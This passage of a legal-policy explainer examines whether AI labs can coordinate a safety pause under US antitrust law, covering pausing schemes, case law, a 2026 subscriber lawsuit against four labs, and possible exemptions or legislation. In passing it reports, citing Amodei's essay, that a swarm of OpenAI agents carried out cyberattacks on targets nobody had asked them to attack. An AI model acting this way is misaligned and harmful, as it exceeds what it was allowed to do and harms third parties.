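A coordinated pause is an agreement among AI labs to stop or slow development or release under stated conditions. Felstead calls the scheme in Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett's *Coordinated Pausing* (2023) the most developed proposal. Under this scheme, models are first tested for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops training it, stops developing and deploying similar models, and withholds related research. Other developers are notified and do the same with their own similar models. Work resumes only after an investigation, and once the developers have added safeguards and met set safety thresholds.

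Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise this. The table gives them with the antitrust risk that Felstead assigns to each.

| Version | What the labs do | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Each decides alone, under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Mutual auditor | Each contracts separately with one auditor, and stops if its own or another lab's model fails | Intermediate: one lab's failure still cuts another's output |
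| Pausing agreement | They contract with each other to commission tests, report failures and stop | Considerable: possible per se condemnation |
| Legal requirement | They stop because a law or regulation obliges them to | None from complying |

Voluntary pausing is the least contested kind of safety commitment. Even the subscribers who sued four AI companies over an alleged slowdown deal do not object to a company deciding on its own to slow down (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

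The mutual auditor is the hardest version to classify. No lab signs anything with a competitor, but each promises to stop when a competitor's model fails, and would have little reason to do so unless the others had made the same promise. Felstead thinks an independent auditor with objective tests and no discretion could help the labs argue for the rule of reason. The argument would draw on *NCAA*, where the product could not exist without some agreement between competitors. The comparison is weak on that point, because labs can build and sell advanced models without any commitment to pause.

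The form of pause that carries the least legal risk is also the least likely to work. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to pause large training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed its letter, but no lab paused. Felstead attributes this to the labs' lack of confidence that the others would stop. In a 2026 essay on AI systems that might design their own successors, Anthropic said it expected to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did so too, but thought that pausing alone would mainly change which developer was ahead.

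The only measures that can overcome the labs' mistrust would also help a plaintiff prove an agreement. A binding commitment assures each lab that it will not be the only one to stop, but it is also the agreement that a Section 1 claim requires. Notifying competitors of a failed test lets them know when to stop, but it also leaves a record of competitors communicating about future products. Verifying the pause requires checking training runs and releases against agreed terms, and a court could learn from the reports what the terms were and who kept to them. Penalties for defection would also both reassure the labs and help prove the agreement. Felstead calls this problem "the real quagmire", and more careful drafting cannot remove it. A well-designed pause will nearly always be an agreement, so its legality depends on whether a court accepts a justification for it.

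### Is there anything for a pause to be ancillary to?

The labs' best argument is that the pause is one of the terms of a real joint testing programme. Suppose one lab's model is found to be able to help design a pathogen. The lab reports this to the programme and stops selling the model. Its competitors receive the warning for free, keep similar models on sale and take its customers. After one such episode, every member has a reason to test less thoroughly or to keep quiet about what it finds, and the programme becomes less effective. This is the free riding that Bork described in *Rothery*. A pause that applies to everyone with a similar model protects the lab that reports honestly from losing its customers to them.

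The second part of the argument concerns demand. A hospital or bank may refuse to buy AI systems it cannot trust, and a disaster at one lab could frighten customers away from all of them. If the testing programme earns that trust, more customers buy, and a short halt now leads to more output later. This claim helps the labs because it presents safety as a benefit to competition, the only kind of benefit that counts under the rule of reason.

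Both parts need evidence, and the free-riding argument is weaker if milder terms than a joint pause would work. The programme could expel a member that kept selling after a warning, or make members share the losses of the lab that reported the flaw. Those terms would protect honest reporting while leaving each lab free to decide whether to stop. The free-riding argument also supports a pause only on models with the capability that the tests found.

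The opposing argument is that a pause is the main purpose of the agreement, not ancillary to it. One test is what would remain without the restraint. The two labs in the example would still test each other's models without the 30-day hold, though less usefully, whereas a pausing agreement without its pause would leave the labs with tests whose main function was to trigger it. If the main purpose is to slow AI development, every length of pause is "necessary" to it, and judges would have to decide how much restraint is in the public interest, which is the "sea of doubt" Taft warned about. *Dagher* would not help the labs, because they would not have merged their operations and would still compete in everything the pause did not cover.

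The 2025 evaluation shows that labs value testing for its own sake, so a testing programme need not be a pretext. But it also shows that they can test each other's models without a pause, which makes a pause harder to justify as necessary. The labs could reply that published tests of models already on sale exposed neither company to much free riding, whereas a lab that reported a dangerous flaw in an unreleased model would give up a launch. On balance, the opposing argument is stronger against a general slowdown, but a short pause on closely similar models, added to a testing programme that the labs already run and pay for, has a fair chance of being judged under the rule of reason.

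### Public safety as a defence

A pause judged under the rule of reason still needs a justification that courts accept, and the main obstacle is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The Society had 69,000 members, including about 12,000 consulting engineers who designed bridges, factories and other structures. Its code of ethics barred them from giving a client any price that would allow comparison with another engineer until the client had chosen an engineer. If the client insisted on comparing prices first, the engineer had to withdraw. The government sued in 1972.

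The Society argued that the ban protected the public because competition on price would tempt engineers to bid too low and then save money by designing badly, and people could be hurt. The trial court made no finding on whether this ever happened, and the Supreme Court held that it did not need to. Justice John Paul Stevens observed that the ban could work as intended only if it kept prices up. Congress had already decided that competition improves goods and services, including their safety, and the Society could not ask a court to reconsider. Stevens called its defence a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". An engineer could still refuse to quote a price, and a client could still choose on reputation alone, but engineers could not together make that choice for every client.

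Labs that defend a pause by saying that racing makes AI dangerous are making the engineers' argument that competition makes a product unsafe. Their restraint is, if anything, more severe, because the engineers still offered their services and negotiated fees once a client had chosen one of them, while a pause can keep a product off the market altogether.

Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient with a monitored pause that only a failed test can trigger, because the worst risks from AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who are not party to any transaction. The argument has some force, since Stevens reasoned that competition improves safety when buyers can choose among alternative offers. A company buying an AI model has good reason to pay for one that will not leak its data, but much less reason to pay for one that cannot help a stranger design a pathogen. Competition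 for buyers therefore gives labs little incentive to prevent harm that buyers don't bear.

But the engineers' case also involved risks to strangers. A bridge can collapse on people who never hired the engineer, and the Court expressly considered defective products that harm "the public at large", such as cars, drugs and aircraft parts. It still refused to make an exception, because so many products are dangerous that the exception would amount to repealing the statute. The remaining difference with AI is the scale of the possible harm. A judge may find that hard to ignore, but the Court directed requests for special treatment of an industry to Congress. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust: The Bounds of Safety Cooperation* (2026), a survey of unnamed antitrust experts, one expert reads the case as arguably ruling out any reduction in competition in exchange for safety. The same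 expert fears that if courts accepted safety as a reason, they would soon hear many other social and economic ones.

The decision leaves a little room for joint safety commitments. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, agreed with the result but would not have implied that every professional ethics rule with an overall anticompetitive effect is unlawful. In a footnote, Stevens noted that courts had upheld marketing restraints related to a product's safety when they were "reasonably ancillary" to the seller's main purpose of protecting the public. That is close to the claim the labs would like to make, but the footnote concerns a seller's marketing of its own product and requires that the restraint have no anticompetitive effect. A joint halt by leading labs could hardly meet that condition.

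Labs would therefore do better to defend a restraint by showing how it benefits their customers. They could support the 30-day hold with records of flaws that the tests caught before customers encountered them. A pause meant to prevent a catastrophe is harder to defend this way, because most of the people it would protect are not customers.

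## Do labs need an antitrust exemption to slow down together?

In September 2026 the heads of four leading AI companies publicly backed a slowdown in AI development. Within a week, some of their customers sued them over it. The industry, the White House and antitrust lawyers were soon debating whether labs should get an antitrust exemption.

### The call for a slowdown

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), gave two reasons for slowing down. AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, and a swarm of OpenAI agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators the same access as employees. He also called on companies in democratic countries to set common safety standards and limit "the rate of unchecked AI progress", though he did not want anyone to stop training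 models. He asked those countries' governments to seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

Amodei warned that some useful forms of coordination between companies were "legally challenging" and would need government support. The government could mediate, or it could stay out of the talks and "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in Fortune, *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws*, 2026).

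The essay appeared on 12 September. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all said that day that they agreed. Altman later welcomed the idea of federal safety requirements, but said OpenAI did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or a new law before it began. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed a day later that joint work with Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been under way for several weeks.

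### The subscribers' case

*Buist v. Anthropic* began on 18 September in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege that the companies made a horizontal agreement to improve competing products more slowly, so that customers get less for the same monthly fee. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times the proven loss).

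The plaintiffs do not claim that the labs' safety concerns are fake. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, says that AI could kill everyone if private agreements between profit-seeking companies govern its safety. The plaintiffs also do not object to the labs asking Congress for regulation or an exemption. They give up little by conceding this, because antitrust law generally does not reach competitors who lobby the government together, under a line of Supreme Court cases that began with *Noerr* in 1961.

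The plaintiffs' evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents or confidential witnesses. The complaint describes the agreement as "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and the other executives' replies as the acceptance. Press coverage dates from the days after the filing and reports no ruling, so only the allegations can be assessed for now.

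The plaintiffs' hardest task is to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that a complaint must allege facts that plausibly suggest competitors agreed, and that parallel conduct alone is not enough. The subscribers have somewhat more than parallel conduct, since the executives endorsed the same proposal within hours. But endorsing a proposal is different from promising to carry it out, and the quoted statements do not specify how much anyone would slow down, when they would start, or how long the slowdown would last. Amodei also wrote that coordination would need government support, which sounds more like a request for permission than an offer competitors could immediately accept.

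Lehane's confirmation is the plaintiffs' strongest evidence, because it shows that three of the four companies were in contact. But the plaintiffs treat the essay as the offer that led to the joint work, and that can't be right if the work started weeks earlier. Lehane did not name SpaceXAI as a partner, so the case against that company depends heavily on Musk's reply. And labs can work together on tests or standards without agreeing to slow down.

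The plaintiffs also treat the talk of a waiver as proof that the labs knew they were coordinating illegally. This inference is weak, because companies may ask for legal clarity when the law is uncertain. Felstead notes that Anthropic asked federal officials for guidance on safety coordination in 2024. Still, a judge deciding whether to dismiss the case will ask only whether an agreement is plausible. If the case proceeds, the plaintiffs can demand internal messages showing what the weeks of joint work were about.

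Injury is the other weak point in the subscribers' case. Under the per se rule they would not have to prove harm to the market, but to win damages they must still show that they themselves lost money or property. The pipe makers' customers could have compared the price they paid with the much lower price at which a member foundry could have supplied them at a profit. A subscriber would have to show how good a chatbot would have been by a given month without the agreement, and how much of the subscription fee that difference represents. The alleged agreement was six days old when the plaintiffs sued. An injunction is a more realistic aim because it requires only a threatened loss.

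*Buist* concerns an alleged pact between competitors, so an earlier suit by ChatGPT users over a supplier's terms is of limited help in predicting its result. The users accused Microsoft of undermining OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud computing. A California federal judge dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the dispute to arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*.

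### Could the defendants plead ancillarity?

Defendants in federal court may plead inconsistent defences, so the labs could deny any agreement and also argue that, if there was one, it was ancillary to joint safety work. The test from *Aya* would apply in Northern California, which is in the Ninth Circuit.

This defence would almost certainly fail if the agreement was what the subscribers describe. A general slowdown serves no particular joint project, and Amodei's essay presents slowing down as the goal in itself. The defence would be useful if the evidence showed a narrower agreement. For example, if the joint work Lehane mentioned was a testing programme with a hold on releases, like the 30-day one discussed earlier, the three labs could defend the hold as ancillary, though SpaceXAI could not rely on a programme it had not joined. The labs' main defence is therefore likely to be that they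 never agreed, with ancillarity as a fallback.

### Who wants an exemption, and who opposes it

The labs can argue for an exemption without showing that they would lose in court, because a safety agreement might survive the rule of reason and still put its members through years of litigation. Felstead writes that a lab's lawyers would have to consider treble damages, follow-on class actions, and state attorneys general, who can sue even if federal officials choose not to. *Buist* is an example of this risk, and it followed only an exchange of public statements.

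The labs have not all asked for the same thing. Amodei wrote about a narrow waiver for conversations between labs, and Altman saw no need to wait for one. AI companies have also approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The narrow waiver would let labs compare test results and discuss risks, but they would need the broad exemption to agree to limit how fast they develop AI.

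In business, a moat is whatever keeps competitors away from a company's customers, so the Trump administration's "moat-digging" reply implies that the leading labs want to protect their position and are using safety as the reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom, but raises a related objection: Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf asks whether the industry should be allowed to regulate itself.

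The suspicion that a pact would protect the leading labs is reasonable, but it applies to some pacts more than others. If only the four leaders slow down, other companies get time to catch up, which shrinks the leaders' advantage. A pact would protect the leaders if it let them impose their terms on newcomers. It would also protect them if no outsider could catch up in time, because they could then spend less on competing with one another without losing customers.

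At the end of September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises the administration's message to the industry as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Refusing an exemption is consistent with that message, because a company can tighten its own controls without making an agreement with a competitor. But labs could not treat the accord as permission for a joint slowdown, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940) that officials' tacit approval of a price-fixing scheme gives its members no immunity.

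Opposition also comes from critics who want stronger government action on AI. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and instead propose a structure for safety talks that labs could use until "real leadership arrives in Washington". Evan Miller of the law firm V&E likewise argues, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, that labs have more room for joint safety work under existing avenues than the debate over a waiver suggests. These proposals address Amodei's request for protected conversations better than the request for a coordinated slowdown. Labs in well-organised talks can avoid discussing prices and launch dates, but a limit on development would still be an output restriction.

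In November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, polled antitrust experts. Most opposed an exemption but thought guidance from the antitrust agencies would be useful. One said that industries have often set anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Others expected Congress to write a clumsy law that technology would soon overtake, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance. One preferred to regulate AI directly, and at least one was open to an exemption, arguing that explicit coordination without one would gradually erode antitrust law.

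The Chamber chose the experts and didn't publish a count of their answers, so the poll is a better guide to the arguments than to how common each view is among lawyers. Guidance also has a practical limit, because an agency can tell labs what it won't challenge but can't prevent a suit like *Buist*.

### What each legal route would protect

The options differ mainly in whom they stop from suing and in whether they cover a promise to slow down.

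| Route | What it protects | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | One described plan, from a Justice Department suit for the time being | Suits by customers, competitors and states |
| New agency guidelines | Types of cooperation that the agencies say they will not challenge | The same suits, and a later change of policy |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing under a contract, from the per se rule; notified ventures also avoid treble damages | Limits on supplying or marketing a product |
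| Exemption on the cybersecurity model | Exchange of information and assistance about AI risks, from antitrust liability | An agreement to pause |
| Statute ordering a pause | Whatever each lab must do to comply | Joint commitments beyond what the statute requires |

A business review letter is the quickest route because it needs no new law or policy. A company describes a plan to the Justice Department, which replies that it does not intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. Even a favourable letter reflects only the department's present intention. Felstead suggests that labs may have avoided asking because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain than before and afraid of an investigation. A letter could still be useful for a joint testing programme, but one for a general slowdown looks unobtainable while the administration regards the idea as an attempt to keep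 out competitors.

Guidelines would help more companies at once. The guidelines that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew in December 2024 included "safety zones" for collaborations that the agencies presumed lawful. One covered partners with a combined market share of no more than 20 percent. Another covered research ventures that faced at least three independent competing efforts. Felstead doubts that either would help the leading labs, so new guidelines would need a safe harbour based on what the labs do together rather than their size. The two agencies set a precedent in a 2014 statement that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity information should not raise antitrust concerns.

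In 2026 the agencies opened a joint inquiry into new guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead reported in June that several respondents had asked the agencies to protect joint safety work. The agencies do not seem to have issued the guidance by mid-November, when the Chamber's experts were still calling for it.

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act protects labs against private plaintiffs too. Congress passed the original version in 1984 because it feared that antitrust suits were discouraging joint research. If labs sign a contract to run experiments, test models or exchange research findings, courts must apply the rule of reason under both federal antitrust law and similar state laws. If the labs also notify the two agencies, they can limit damages to the actual loss, so subscribers who proved that a venture had cost them $50 million would recover that amount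 instead of $150 million. In some cases, a venture that wins in court can also recover its legal fees.

The Act's definition of a joint venture excludes agreements that restrict the marketing, distribution or provision of a product. The two labs in the earlier example could therefore rely on the Act for their joint tests but probably not for the 30-day hold on releases. The hold could still be legal, but the labs would have to argue under ordinary antitrust law that it is ancillary to the tests. Felstead proposes amending the Act to cover pauses that respond to a specific risk, if the process is transparent, time-limited and open to review.

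The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 goes further and removes antitrust liability altogether, but only when companies exchange signs of a cyberattack, defensive measures and related assistance. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a similar bill for AI. It would exempt information or assistance that companies exchange to prevent, investigate or mitigate a "frontier model risk", though the federal agencies could still seek an injunction against anticompetitive conduct.

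An exemption of this type comes close to what Amodei asked for in September. It would let one lab warn another that its model had helped a tester design a pathogen, and explain how to block the request. It probably would not cover a mutual promise to stop training, which is not information or, on a natural reading, assistance. The 2015 Act also does not permit companies to exchange information about future competitive plans, which labs would need to do to coordinate a slowdown.

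Section 708 of the Defense Production Act might allow a wider waiver. It lets the President approve voluntary agreements between companies that help provide for national defence, and gives participants a defence against antitrust claims. Felstead mentions it as a subject for further study. An agreement between labs would need the President's approval, which this administration has given no sign of granting.

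### A law in place of a pact

A statute that orders labs to slow down would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a law is not an agreement with a competitor. Felstead calls legislation the cleanest solution and the least likely in the near term.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) proposed legislation of this kind. The legislation would require risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators inside each lab. It would also limit how quickly AI systems could build their successors, with a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help develop the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". The proposal relies less on coordination between labs than the September essay did, because Congress would impose the wait.

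A statute would also help in Europe. An American waiver would not bind the European Commission, so Article 101 would still apply to any pact that labs signed under the waiver and that affected trade in the EU. But if each lab separately complied with an American law, there would be no agreement for the Commission to prohibit.

A statute would also answer part of Karpf's objection, because elected officials rather than the leading company would set the pace. It would not end the suspicion that established companies want to keep out competitors, since they can also lobby for rules that newcomers struggle to meet. Trump rejected the September calls for regulation and called efforts to limit AI part of a "conspiracy".

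If Congress specified in the law which capability triggers a wait, or let a regulator decide, each lab could comply without consulting the others. If the law told labs only to pace themselves responsibly, they would have to agree with each other on the trigger and the length of the wait, and customers could challenge that agreement under Section 1.
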